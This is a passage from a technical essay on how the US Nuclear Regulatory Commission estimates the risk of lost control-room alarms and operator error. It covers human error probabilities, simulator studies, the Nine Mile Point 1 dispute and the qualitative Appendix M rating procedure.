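More than half of the alarm losses happened at shutdown or low power, and the staff's calculations covered neither. The staff had also excluded planned alarm outages during shutdown from their data, so the real share was probably higher. Many automatic safety systems are unavailable during shutdown, and operators have to act by hand. One of Ibarra's three reasons for expecting a low risk therefore does not hold in the conditions where most of the losses occurred. He acknowledged this, and another NRC office was studying shutdown risk at the time.

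The staff had no estimate for alarm losses that operators do not notice. Ibarra argued that a second disturbance would probably reveal the failure at once, unless only individual alarms had failed. The staff's review of two years of reactor trips supported him, since it found no case in which a trip revealed a hidden alarm failure. But operators at both Callaway and Salem were relying on alarms that could not have warned them, and an early warning is most valuable before a disturbance becomes obvious.

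The calculations also left out errors of commission. Ibarra said that training, procedures and good command reduce these errors, but that the staff had no specific insight into how to treat them when alarms are lost. Setting every recovery probability to 1 can therefore bound only the harm from actions that operators fail to take while the plant is at power.

The staff decided that no further NRC action was needed, but Ibarra called working alarms essential to safety over the long term and wanted owners to keep them highly reliable. The two positions are compatible if alarms prevent many small problems from becoming disturbances, but the staff did not estimate that benefit.

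### Analyses of individual events

A month after the Nine Mile Point 2 event, Oak Ridge National Laboratory sent the NRC a preliminary precursor analysis that estimated the conditional core damage probability at 1.4E-5. *Preliminary ASP Analysis of Recent Nine Mile Point 2 Event* (Mays, 1991) describes the analysis as subject to revision.

The analysis used failed equipment as its surrogate. The analysts could not tell exactly what the loss of power had done to the plant's ordinary systems, so they conservatively assumed that three were unavailable: the normal water supply to the reactor, the systems that carry heat away through the turbine plant, and the hydraulic system for the control rods. They also treated as unavailable one emergency cooling train that had been out for maintenance.

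The analysts considered whether stress should raise the operators' probabilities of failing to recover equipment, but decided that the existing values were still appropriate. These ranged from 0.04 for simple actions in the control room to 1 for actions that nobody could complete in time. The analysts recognized that the lack of information might have led operators to make mistakes, such as responding to a shutdown failure that had not happened, but did not include this in the calculation.

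The estimate therefore probably overstates the risk from equipment failure and understates the risk from human error. An action with a failure probability of 0.04 could become up to 25 times more likely to fail, and the analysis does not show how much that would add to the estimate. The event was notable for its loss of alarms and displays, but 1.4E-5 does not measure the risk from losing them.

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick, Cletcher and colleagues, 1992), the final report for 1991, kept the event on its list of precursors. The programme listed only events with a conditional core damage probability of at least 1E-6.

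An alarm failure without a reactor trip could easily be left out before anyone calculated its risk. According to the NRC's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1993), analysts started mainly from licensee event reports. Most of the 110 alarm and computer losses had no such report. The analysts also rejected events with no appreciable effect on safety systems and set aside others that their models could not reasonably represent. From the 1,022 reports they reviewed for 1992, they selected 27 events as precursors.

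The NRC also selected events for review if the owner had declared an Alert or a higher class of emergency, as at Palo Verde. But the risk model still had no event for alarms.

Callaway appeared again in the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, published in 2002, ten years after the failure. Analysts at a national laboratory in Idaho identified 37 significant events in which human performance had played a part. They calculated the risk of 23 with newer SPAR models and analysed the other 14, including Callaway, only qualitatively. According to the report, these 14 involved operating modes or conditions outside the scope of the models. Callaway had been at full power, so the obstacle was probably the condition, a loss of alarms that no basic event represented.

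### Putting a value on a better control room

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC considered requiring better control rooms, so it had to estimate the benefit of an improvement rather than the severity of a failure. The staff ranked possible improvements by comparing their cost with the reduction in risk. *Task I.D*, part of the NRC's record of generic safety issues, shows how they did this for three proposals. For each, they assumed a percentage fall in operator error and recalculated the frequency of core melt.

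| Proposed improvement | Assumed fall in operator error | Fall in core-melt frequency at a pressurized-water reactor, per year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays showing which safety systems are out of service | 2% | 8.7E-7 | $48.6 million |
| Design standard for new control rooms | 3% | 9E-7 | $1.39 million |
| Computer system that diagnoses disturbances early | 2%, plus fewer disturbances | 4.4E-6 | $363 million |

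For the design standard, the staff took existing risk models of two plants, Oconee 3 and Grand Gulf 1, and identified every quantity that depended on direct operator action. At Oconee, the accident sequences involved had a combined core-melt frequency of 3.1E-5 a year. Reducing the operator error probabilities by 3% lowered that frequency to 3.01E-5.

The staff then converted the change into radiation dose. They estimated that the standard would spare the public 2.2 man-rem (a unit of total dose across a population) a year at each pressurized-water reactor and 1.2 at each boiling-water reactor. Over 30 years at ten pressurized-water and five boiling-water reactors, the total came to 840 man-rem, at a cost of about $1.4 million. The staff ranked the issue as medium priority.

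The staff's result mostly restates their assumption that the standard would reduce operator error by 3%. Three per cent of 3.1E-5 is 9.3E-7, almost exactly the reduction the staff calculated. If they had assumed 30%, the calculated benefit would have been about ten times as large. The NRC acknowledged that the reduction in human error was hard to quantify and that the 3% figure was "subject to large uncertainty".

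The staff were valuing an improvement to control rooms that already had alarms and displays, whereas a severity rating concerns the loss of something operators relied on. The small percentages therefore do not show that control room aids are unimportant. If a loss doubled all the operator error probabilities in the Oconee calculation, and each sequence contained one such error, the core-melt frequency would rise by 3.1E-5 per year. The loss would then pass today's Green limit after about 12 days. The increase would be larger if some sequences required two errors.

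The diagnostic computer shows how such an estimate can fail to support a decision. The staff gave it a medium priority, assuming it would reduce operator errors by 2% and halve the number of disturbances. They calculated that fewer shutdowns would save owners about $870 million, more than twice the cost. After a closer review, they decided that the safety benefit was too uncertain to justify requiring the system and that savings for the owners did not justify it either. They called for research into how it would affect operators.

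The staff had meanwhile begun work on the question the commissioners would ask about alarms. The NRC's *Task HF5* gave high priority to estimating the public risk from human error in using control room alarms. A related project on control stations elsewhere in the plant also had high priority. Surveyors found poor lighting, poor labels and obstructed instruments at those stations, but the staff curtailed the work when new risk studies put the potential benefit well below what they had expected.

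The alarm project, by contrast, ended because the NRC merged it into a programme to write guidance for reviewing advanced control room designs. The memorandum closing the issue is dated 29 June 1993, less than four weeks after the staff told the commissioners that they knew of no method for comparing operators with and without alarms.

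## How accurate human error estimates are

The human error probability (HEP) is often the least reliable number in a severity rating, and a rating that uses a higher HEP as a surrogate for the missing safety function depends on it almost entirely. The White and Yellow bands each span a factor of ten, so the colour is reliable only if analysts can estimate the HEP to better than a factor of ten.

### What a tenfold disagreement does to a colour

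Suppose two analysts agree on everything except one HEP, and ΔCDF is proportional to that HEP. If one analyst's HEP is ten times the other's, their ratings can match only if both are Green or both are Red, because multiplying any White or Yellow ΔCDF by ten moves it into the next band.

Smaller disagreements also matter. In the table, the lower result is assumed to be White and equally likely to fall anywhere in that band on a logarithmic scale.

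| Ratio of the two HEPs | Chance that the higher one gives Yellow |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 100% |

At the invented plant, with the alarm broken for 30 days, an HEP of 0.05 gives a ΔCDF of 3.3E-7 (Green) and an HEP of 0.5 gives 4.0E-6 (White). The results differ by a factor of 12 rather than 10 because the calculation subtracts the ordinary HEP of 0.01 from each.

Analysts have less room to disagree when operators have lost an aid, because the human error probability (HEP) is then higher and cannot exceed 1. If the lower estimate is 0.5, the higher one can be at most twice as large. Estimates for well-equipped operators can differ by a much larger factor, because their HEPs may be 0.01 or 0.0001.

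### Testing predictions against crews

Researchers have developed about fifty methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), the estimation of human error probabilities. Two large studies tested some of them by asking analysts to predict how real crews would perform in a simulator. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the lessons from the first study, which used a research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

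*Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes a study with 14 licensed crews and 13 teams of analysts. The crews had to carry out nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater. Without knowing how the crews had done, the analysts estimated a human error probability (HEP) for each action and named the conditions they expected to help or hinder the crews.

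An independent group of experts then compared the predictions with the crews' performance. They counted the crews that failed each action, judged how difficult it had been, and checked whether the harder actions had received higher human error probabilities (HEPs). They also checked whether the analysts had identified the conditions that caused the crews trouble. A team could therefore estimate the HEPs well but misidentify those conditions, or the reverse. The NRC reported strengths and limitations of each method and of human reliability analysis in general.

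If only one team uses a method, a poor prediction could be the fault of either the method or the team. The second study, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), assigned several teams to each method, which let the researchers separate the two causes (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*). The study used crews at a US plant simulator and organizations from five countries. The NRC found significant agreement between the conclusions of the two studies, so the lessons of the first probably do not depend on one laboratory or one set of crews.

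Fourteen crews are enough to show that one action is much harder than another, but too few to check a low human error probability (HEP). If the true probability of failure were 0.19, all 14 crews would succeed about one time in 20. Seeing no failures is therefore compatible with an HEP of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the HEP is 0.01, researchers would need about 300 crews.

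Simulators also test only part of what people do at a plant. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) cites an NRC review of operating events that found 270 human errors. Latent errors, such as mistakes in design or maintenance that stay hidden until something else goes wrong, were four times as common as errors with an immediate effect. A crew's performance during a simulated accident reveals little about how often latent errors occur.

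### Splitting a task into steps

Analysts can also disagree because they divide the same task differently. Boring and Joe describe an earlier European benchmark, the Ispra study, in which several teams analysed the same problem in three phases. In the first phase, the teams chose different human failures to analyse, so their results were hard to compare. In the second, the organizers defined the failures more explicitly, but the teams' HEPs still varied considerably, partly because some teams split the task more finely and got lower values. In the third, the organizers fixed the steps and gave every team the same event tree.

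Splitting a task lowers the HEP when the analyst treats the steps as separate chances to catch a mistake. Suppose the operators at the invented plant fail to start the backup only if they miss the alarm, miss a gauge and ignore a supervisor's question. If each failure has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the HEP is 0.001. Under SPAR-H's moderate dependence, where each failure makes the next more likely, the HEP is 0.0052. The Ispra teams that split tasks most finely did not account well for dependence, and the study describes their HEPs as unrealistically low.

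Splitting a task into steps raises the estimated human error probability (HEP) when every step has to succeed. For a task with fourteen necessary steps, a failure probability of 0.001 per step gives a total of 0.014, and 0.01 per step gives 0.13. An analyst who applies a whole-task probability to every step will therefore get a much higher HEP.

When rating severity, the analyst should split the task the same way with and without the aid. Otherwise, part of the calculated rise in risk comes from the change in method.

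### What simulator databases add

Crews' regular simulator training can supply far more data than a special experiment. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) explains how to estimate human error probabilities from two collections of training records. The NRC developed SACADA, in which plant staff record whether crews met each training objective. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX, for which specialists review videos and logs.

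SACADA divides a simulated malfunction into short elements, such as identifying the damaged steam generator or starting to cool the reactor. One tube rupture scenario has 14. To estimate an HEP, an analyst picks the elements that are critical to success, finds records of elements performed under similar conditions, and divides the failures by the attempts. The analyst then combines the results:

HEP = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

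Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the failure probabilities of the critical elements. Finding similar conditions is difficult. SACADA distinguishes 60,000 to 3 million combinations of conditions for each of its four types of mental task, so most combinations have too few records. Some analysts use statistical tests to decide which combinations to pool, and others use expert judgment.

Another approach starts from a prior estimate and updates it with whatever records match exactly. Kim and colleagues give this formula:

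new estimate = (prior estimate × prior weight + failures) ÷ (prior weight + attempts)

One option is a very small prior weight, such as 0.001, which lets the data dominate, but a single record can then determine the estimate. If the prior estimate is 0.01 and there is only one matching record, the new estimate is about 1E-5 if that record is a success and about 1 if it is a failure. An analyst who uses this approach for a rare condition, such as a missing display, needs to check how many records the estimate is based on.

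HuREX breaks procedures into even smaller tasks. Its table for one Korean reactor design, the APR1400, had 45,000 rows, each recording a task, whether the crew succeeded, and the conditions at the time. HuREX also distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. To get a human error probability, analysts add up the failure probabilities of the critical tasks. This works when the probabilities are small, but three tasks with a failure probability of 0.5 each would add up to 1.5. If the tasks are independent, the correct probability that at least one fails is 0.875. Analysts are more likely to encounter probabilities this high when they rate a lost aid.

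IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer method, uses data from a wider range of sources. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sorted findings from nuclear operations, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment into 27 tables. Three tables support the method's base probabilities, and 17 cover the factors that adjust them. Others cover the lowest plausible HEPs, dependence, recovery from errors, and the time people take.

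This lets analysts trace a human error probability (HEP) back to evidence, which they mostly can't do with SPAR-H's multipliers. But they still need judgment to apply another industry's finding about missing information to a reactor crew. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainties in older methods are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

### The comparison that a surrogate needs

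Ideally, researchers would estimate the effect of losing an aid by having similar crews face the same accident with and without it. The two simulator studies instead mainly tested whether analysts could predict how crews would perform in a given scenario. A method could rank 13 actions correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much one alarm contributes to any of them.

HuREX comes closer, because each row records whether an instrument had failed during the scenario, so analysts can compare error rates with and without a failed instrument. The comparison is not controlled, though, because scenarios with failed instruments may also be harder in other ways. Kim and colleagues also require that the procedures and displays in the analysis match those in the simulator, or that the analyst account for any difference. Losing an aid changes the displays, so the records apply directly only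 if crews trained with a similar loss.

A controlled experiment could be small. In the 30-day alarm case, the analyst had to choose between human error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose 14 crews faced the accident without the alarm, and researchers chose 0.5 if at least four crews failed and 0.1 otherwise. They would choose wrongly about 4% of the time if the true value were 0.1, and about 3% if it were 0.5.

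The experiment would be less decisive if the true value lay between the two, and crews in a simulator may be unusually alert because they expect something to go wrong. Even so, the human error probability (HEP) is much easier to measure without an aid than with one, because crews without an aid fail often enough for the failures to be counted.

### The dispute over Nine Mile Point 1

In 2013, the NRC and the owner of Nine Mile Point 1 in New York disagreed about the colour of a finding, although their calculations were almost identical. The reactor is next to the one that lost its alarms in 1991. The NRC's *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2013) contains the preliminary decision and the analysis behind it.

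On 16 April, the day after the reactor shut down for refuelling, a contractor opened the wrong electrical cabinet. An interlock on the door cut off one of the plant's supplies of control power. This produced a false high-temperature signal to stop the cooling pump, but the pump kept running because its breaker could not operate without control power. The operators missed the signal, although it was visible on an alarm panel, in the alarm log and on the computer displays.

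An hour later, on the crew's third attempt to restore the power, the supply came back for a moment and the breaker stopped the pump. No further alarm came in, but several minutes later an operator noticed the loss of cooling from a falling temperature in a connected system. The crew restored cooling about half an hour after the pump stopped, when the water had warmed to 145°F. Without cooling, the water would have started to boil after about 110 minutes and uncovered the core after about nine hours.

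The deficiency was an inadequate procedure for restoring the power. The NRC had no shutdown model of the plant, so its analyst adapted the at-power model and set the probability of losing cooling to 1, because it had happened. Automatic injection of water was switched off for a test, which left everything to the operators. Core damage would mainly have required two errors:

- The operators fail to restore cooling in the first five hours or so (an HEP of 4.2E-4).
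- They then fail to add water before core damage (4.0E-5).

The analyst found no specific dependence between the two errors. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 1.7E-8, and all the routes to core damage together came to 6.1E-8, which is Green. But the NRC's guidance set a minimum joint probability of 1E-6 for severity ratings. The NRC compared its results with those of the owner, Constellation:

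| Joint probability of the two errors | NRC result | Constellation result | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no minimum | 6.1E-8 | 5.6E-8 | Green |
| 1E-7 | 1.4E-7 | 1.6E-7 | Green |
| 5E-7 | 5.4E-7 | 5.6E-7 | Green |
| 1E-6 | 1.1E-6 | 1.1E-6 | White |

The minimum joint probability of 1E-6 therefore determined the preliminary colour. Because the analysis treated the loss of cooling as certain, this minimum alone brought the risk to the top of the Green band, and the other routes to core damage raised the total to 1.05E-6. Lower estimates of the two HEPs would not have changed the colour.

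SPAR-H's formulas, the usual way of representing dependence between errors, would have given a worse colour. Even low dependence would raise the joint probability of the errors to about 2.1E-5, which is Yellow, and high dependence would raise it to 2.1E-4, which is Red. None of the five dependence levels gives White, so the preliminary colour was a compromise between finding no dependence and assuming that some must exist. The analyst also defended the colour from experience, judging that the chance of the crew making such mistakes and not recovering in nine hours was around one in a million.

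Constellation argued that the crew would have had many cues, many ways to add water, and help from the extra staff on site for the outage, who brought the total to 14 licensed operators. The analyst replied that the low human error probabilities already reflected the cues, and that the crew had missed several of them. All the ways of adding water depended on people, so a shared mistake could defeat them all. A 1983 handbook credited only four people in the control room, and noted that wrong diagnoses at Three Mile Island had persisted for more than two hours despite extra help. The analyst knew of no newer guidance on staffing.

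On 23 September, the NRC called the finding "greater than Green" and asked for more information about the cues, the minimum joint probability, and the timing of a radioactive release and an evacuation. The containment was open, and the analyst had assumed that half of core damage accidents would cause a large early release. This assumption gave a result of 5.5E-7 on the release scale, which is also White.

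After a public conference on 1 November, the NRC rated the finding Green. It explained in *Giving Potential Violations Their Due* (2014) that Constellation had shown how quickly the operators identified the problem, and that there were other timely signs of lost cooling and several ways to add water. One of those signs, steam on the refuelling floor, could also hinder the response, because some of the backup equipment needed work outside the control room. The NRC says that a local group, the Alliance for a Green Economy, asked for an analysis of this effect, and that Constellation answered staff questions about it a week after the conference.

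On the preliminary figures, a Green finding required a joint probability below about 9.6E-7, only slightly under the minimum. Accepting a value that low is reasonable, because new cues spread over several hours give a mistaken crew repeated chances to recover. But the crew had overlooked the same signal in three places for an hour, which is some evidence of the dependence that the minimum was meant to cover. The two sets of calculations match closely, but both could be wrong in the same way. If both HEPs were ten times too low, the joint probability would be 1.7E-6 even for independent errors, and the finding would be White.

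### Rankings and sensitivity studies

Inaccurate HEPs can still support some decisions. A method that makes every HEP three times too high still ranks them correctly, so an owner can use it to decide which of several alarms to repair first. The simulator studies are more relevant to this use because they checked whether predicted HEPs followed the difficulty that crews experienced. A finding's colour, however, depends on which side of a fixed threshold it falls, and a correct ranking does not show that.

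Sensitivity studies, in which the analyst changes one assumption at a time, are more useful for choosing a colour. At Nine Mile Point, no longer treating the power supply as failed lowered the result only from 1.05E-6 to 1.0E-6, while removing the minimum joint probability lowered it by a factor of 17. The staff therefore knew which assumption to ask the owner about, but could not tell from the study which value was right.

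A sensitivity study can determine the colour if every plausible human error probability (HEP) gives the same one. For the broken alarm at the invented plant, this works only for short outages. For outages between 3.7 days and the one-year limit on exposure time, HEPs of 0.1 and 1 give different colours. Experiments that ruled out HEPs below 0.5 would determine the colour for most of these outages.

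## Rating a failure by qualitative criteria

The NRC still has to rate a finding when plausible human error probabilities (HEPs) give different colours or the risk model contains no usable surrogate. In these cases, Appendix M of the Significance Determination Process (SDP) lets managers choose a colour by judgment, weighing a list of attributes such as how many layers of protection remained and how long the function was missing. They can use a calculation to narrow the choice.

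The October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (Appendix M) sets out four steps: an initial evaluation, a review of seven attributes, a decision that combines them, and a written record. *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-016* (2026) lists Appendix M among the documents the NRC reissued on 30 April 2026, when it moved its test for "more than Minor" without changing how it evaluates potentially more serious findings.

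### When staff may use Appendix M

Staff can use Appendix M when another part of the SDP directs them to it, as has happened with findings about used-fuel pools. These cases need no planning panel because the NRC has already decided that Appendix M suits them. Otherwise, staff must conclude that no other SDP appendix fits the finding, for instance because the available information cannot support a reliable and efficient evaluation, and a planning panel must agree. The panel must also confirm that the finding is more than Minor and settle the scope, schedule and method of the work. A second panel later chooses the preliminary colour.

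Analysts should use the ordinary tools if they can readily model the failure and understand the main uncertainties well enough. Uncertainty alone does not justify using Appendix M, since every risk calculation has some. The NRC allows Appendix M when existing handbooks and reports cannot supply an adequate value for one of the inputs. A lost alarm might qualify, because these sources may lack an adequate human error probability (HEP) for operators working without the alarm. But SPAR-H has a multiplier for missing displays, so a panel could reasonably decide that the ordinary tools are good enough.

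The NRC does not allow managers to use Appendix M merely because a calculated colour seems too high or too low. Instead, they must keep the colour and seek a deviation from the Action Matrix, which sets the level of oversight. For example, a White finding that managers consider overstated stays White, but they can propose a lighter response to it.

This rule stops managers from choosing a method because it gives the colour they want, but it is hard to enforce because someone who dislikes a result can usually find an uncertain assumption behind it. The planning panel offers some protection, since it meets before the staff determine the preliminary significance, although an analyst may already have a rough figure by then.

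### The initial evaluation

The staff first try to rule out some of the four colours. They can use a simple calculation with what the NRC calls "reasonably conservative assumptions", such as little or no recovery of failed equipment and deliberately high HEPs. They should not do a detailed risk evaluation. If no calculation is possible, they can compare the failure to a similar deficiency that another SDP appendix already rates.

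The staff record the assumptions that most influenced the result, any gaps in the information behind them, and, where practical, how the result changes under different assumptions. If the evaluation shows that the finding is Green, they document it in the inspection report and stop. Otherwise they go on to the attributes.

A deliberately high estimate can rule out only the colours above it. If the highest credible ΔCDF is 8E-6, the finding cannot be Yellow or Red, but it could still be Green. To exclude Green, the staff need a low estimate as well.

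"Reasonably conservative" is also a weaker standard than bounding. If the alarm at the invented plant had been broken for 60 days and the staff used an HEP of 0.5, ΔCDF would be 8.1E-6 and they would exclude Yellow. With the bounding HEP of 1, ΔCDF would be 1.6E-5, which is Yellow. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which assumptions are conservative in a complex system. An assumption that seems to give the worst result may give only the worst result of its kind. For example, setting every human error probability (HEP) to 1 leaves out errors of commission, which can do more harm.

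### The seven attributes

Defence in depth is the attribute with the most detailed guidance. The NRC asks how the failure affected seven features of a plant:

- a reasonable balance between preventing disturbances, preventing core damage, containing radioactive material and preparing for emergencies
- capable equipment, without too much reliance on programmes such as inspection or training to make up for its weaknesses
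- redundancy, independence and diversity in proportion to how often the plant will need the system and how bad the consequences of losing it would be
- protection against a single cause that disables several components
- several physical barriers to a radioactive release, such as the metal cladding around the fuel and the containment building
- protection against human error
- the intent of the plant's design criteria

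The second attribute is safety margin, the extra capacity that designers build into equipment to allow for uncertainty. Staff consider whether the plant still meets the relevant engineering codes and the acceptance limits in its safety analysis. A pump that falls short of its specification but can still cool the core has lost margin, though a PRA that treats pumps as either working or failed would show no change.

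Extent of condition is the range of equipment that the deficiency could affect. A faulty maintenance procedure is usually more serious if it applies to twenty valves rather than one, but staff need a sound technical reason for claiming the wider scope. Degree of degradation is how badly the equipment or programme had deteriorated. A longer exposure time makes the finding more serious. Recovery actions can lower the rating if the plant had already established them.

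The seventh attribute covers any other consideration with a clear connection to safety significance. Before adding one, staff have to ask whether other decision makers would reasonably be expected to raise it too. They should ignore matters relevant only to licensing, facts that show only that there was a deficiency, and arguments that assume failures beyond the one that occurred.

None of these attributes has a scale. In the ordinary calculation, doubling the exposure time doubles ΔCDF. Under Appendix M, a 60-day exposure is worse than a 30-day one, but the guidance sets no number of days at which a finding changes from Green to White.

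The attributes can also double-count what the initial evaluation already included. For example, staff may assume a total failure with no recovery in that evaluation, then treat the total failure as a further reason for a higher colour. The NRC partly addresses this by warning staff who use the first result as an anchor to remember that they biased it on purpose.

### Who decides and what they record

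Inspectors, risk analysts and engineers help weigh the attributes. If they propose a colour above Green, the usual panel of four managers has to reach consensus on it. Appendix M has a one-page table for this purpose, with a row for each attribute, a space for the evidence and a line at the bottom for the colour. The panel's worksheet must also give the steps in the qualitative reasoning and the basis for each.

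The NRC requires the letter announcing the preliminary decision to give enough detail for the plant's owner to understand the basis, but bars the staff from including the worksheet or any other part of the panel's package. An owner who wants to contest the rating therefore has to work from the letter's explanation.

### How the guidance changed

Appendix M grew out of complaints about the SDP in 2002. After an internal dissent and an audit by the NRC's inspector general, a task group recommended better treatment of uncertainty, clearer guidance on decisions and faster results. Managers already reviewed findings that the SDP could not evaluate, but they had no set method. The NRC issued Appendix M in December 2006 to provide one.

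The 2012 edition of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (Appendix M) applied when the risk tools could not give a reasonable estimate within 90 days, which was then the goal for completing a rating. It began with a worst-case evaluation and listed six attributes, with room for others. Staff using it were not to build new models, run experiments or consult outside experts in depth. The revision was meant to clarify when Appendix M applied and to confirm that it covered every area of safety the agency inspects.

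Its use then rose for a time, partly because of findings about protection against external floods. A 2014 review of the SDP recommended clearer entry conditions and a method for combining the attributes. Separately, the NRC's commissioners asked the staff to consider whether qualitative factors needed more clarity so that decisions would be more transparent and predictable.

The staff's answer was a scoring system, set out in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making* (2016). This draft divided most attributes into several criteria. Staff would rate each attribute as low, medium or high in importance, give all of them equal weight, and combine them as follows:

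| Importance of the attributes | Effect on the preliminary colour |
|---|---|
| One or two low | No change |
| One low and one medium | May stay the same |
| Two medium | May rise |
| One or more high | Should rise |

The colour could not rise above the limit set by the initial bounding evaluation.

The scoring would have been easier to check than a general discussion, but it had odd results. An effect rated low had, by definition, no consequential impact. Yet if a deficiency had low-rated effects on more than three criteria of one attribute, the attribute's importance rose to high, which was enough to raise the colour. Equipment that had stopped working would also normally score high for degree of degradation, so many complete failures would have moved towards the worst-case colour even if operators could easily have coped.

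The draft also counted existing "cross-cutting issues", which are patterns of weakness in areas such as human performance. A broken pump could therefore have been rated as more serious at a plant with a poor record, even if it posed the same risk as at other plants.

The NRC dropped the scoring system, citing feedback from inside and outside the agency, other changes that had made the SDP more efficient, and declining use of Appendix M. The staff chose a narrower revision, and in October 2018 they released a marked-up draft of *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* for industry comment.

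That draft removed the 90-day test and allowed Appendix M only where no other appendix suited the finding. It also replaced the worst-case evaluation with a reasonably conservative one, because the old wording implied that staff should set every input to its extreme. The seven features of defence in depth came from a guide to licence changes that the NRC had revised that January. The draft also dropped the question of whether the owner had missed chances to find the problem. That question concerned the owner's diligence more than risk.

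The NRC's *Change Notice 19-002* (2019) put the new edition into effect on 10 January 2019. A five-year review in 2024 made only editorial changes.

### Findings that went through Appendix M

The NRC describes three kinds of findings that staff have rated this way, but does not identify the plants or the colours assigned. In each case, staff used Appendix M to assess what the other tools did not cover.

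Some findings concerned protection against external floods, such as walls, seals and procedures that keep water away from safety equipment. These findings contributed to the temporary rise in use. According to the 2016 draft, natural hazards are difficult because a finding may be the first of its kind, and staff may need extensive resources to review the range of methods and data that could apply.

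Suppose a missing seal leaves a plant exposed to a large flood for a year, and such a flood would certainly cause core damage. If the seal would otherwise have worked almost every time, ΔCDF is nearly equal to the frequency of the flood. A flood frequency estimate of 5E-7 a year makes the finding Green, 5E-6 makes it White and 5E-5 makes it Yellow. Studying the plant's pumps or operators would not narrow this range of estimates.

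Other findings concerned FLEX, the portable emergency pumps and generators. At the time, analysts had little basis for estimating how reliable this equipment was or how well workers would perform outside the control room, and a separate SDP appendix for FLEX was sometimes unsuitable. The NRC now considers these problems largely solved, and the staff have added FLEX to their risk models.

The third kind involved a plant that had packaged radioactive material wrongly for transport. The SDP appendix for public radiation safety had no rule for this mistake because nobody had anticipated it. Staff used Appendix M to rate the finding while others wrote the missing rule.

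Appendix M worked as a temporary measure for FLEX and packaging findings, which both later moved to more specific methods, one to a risk model and the other to a fixed rule. It is less clear what should replace Appendix M for a rare flood, where the main obstacle is a shortage of evidence about the flood itself.

### Judgment against numbers

Some critics object that Appendix M gives managers too much freedom. According to the NRC, people inside and outside the agency had reported that its use may have led to "less than optimal decision making". Plant owners have a practical reason to share this concern, because the attributes in Appendix M have no weights. An owner can show that a fact is wrong but not how much it contributed to the colour. At Nine Mile Point 1, by contrast, the owner and the NRC could see which assumption separated Green from White, and the owner could gather evidence about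 it.

The opposite worry is that a poorly supported number will replace sound judgment. In the flood example, an analyst could report a ΔCDF of 4.7E-6 and a White finding, and the decimal place would make the estimate look more precise than it is. The NRC similarly notes that when an initiating event's frequency is uncertain and the remaining protection is likely to fail, a small change in the estimated frequency can lead to a different level of regulatory response.

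The NRC answers the first objection mainly by citing procedural limits. Managers cannot use Appendix M to escape an unwelcome result, a planning panel usually has to approve its use, and the initial evaluation limits the colours available. The agency answers the second by saying that engineering judgment and regulatory experience are acceptable grounds for a risk-informed decision. It also argues that waiting for a better calculation delays the extra inspection and corrective action that a White or higher finding can trigger.

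These replies justify having such a procedure, but they don't show whether two panels would give the same finding the same colour. The NRC's process for developing new SDP tools includes testing them, preferably on real findings, and recording the results in the technical basis. The technical basis for Appendix M reports no such test. The agency could run one with little effort by giving several panels the same set of past findings and comparing their colours, as researchers did when they gave several teams of analysts the same simulated accidents.

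A qualitative rating does not remove the uncertainty that led staff to choose it. A panel rating the missing flood seal still needs some view of how likely the flood is, because losing every barrier against an event that never happens adds no risk. A calculation makes that view explicit, whereas a table of attributes may leave it implicit in a sentence about defence in depth.

### SDP appendices with fixed rules

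Other parts of the SDP, most clearly emergency preparedness, use set qualitative criteria instead of core damage frequency or open-ended judgment. If a plant's warning sirens fail, core damage is no more likely, so ΔCDF is zero, but people nearby may learn of an accident too late. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) discusses emergency preparedness in terms of defence in depth and the last line of defence.

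The NRC's *IMC 0609 Appendix B* (2026) therefore uses qualitative analysis with set decision paths. It has one diagram for findings about an owner's critique, another for failures to correct a weakness, and a separate logic for failures to comply with a requirement. The NRC's *IMC 0609, Appendix D* (2026), which covers the public's exposure to radiation, also consists of connected decision diagrams, and staff must take each issue through every branch that applies.

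With fixed rules, most of the judgment is made when the rule is written rather than in the individual case. Two inspectors who agree on the facts should reach the same colour, and an owner can see in advance what will count. But a rule covers only the failures its writers thought of, as the packaging case showed.

Rules can also differ in how they treat multiple failures. When rating security findings, NRC staff may not combine separate deficiencies into one of greater significance. If one deficiency has several examples, staff rate it by the most significant example. Under Appendix M, a problem that affects more equipment is usually more serious.

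A finding's rating can depend heavily on where the rules set a threshold. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035*, issued on 3 August 2026, revised the rules for workers' exposure to radiation. Previously, "compromised ability to assess dose" and "substantial potential for overexposure" were thresholds for a finding above Green. Now they indicate only that a deficiency is more than Minor.

Losing the ability to assess dose is like losing a control room alarm, because it injures nobody directly but leaves people without information they need to protect themselves. Losing this ability endangers a plant's workers as much as it did in July, but the loss alone no longer puts the finding above Green. The result of a surrogate calculation would change in this way only if someone changed its inputs or the colour thresholds.

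### The 30-day alarm loss under Appendix M

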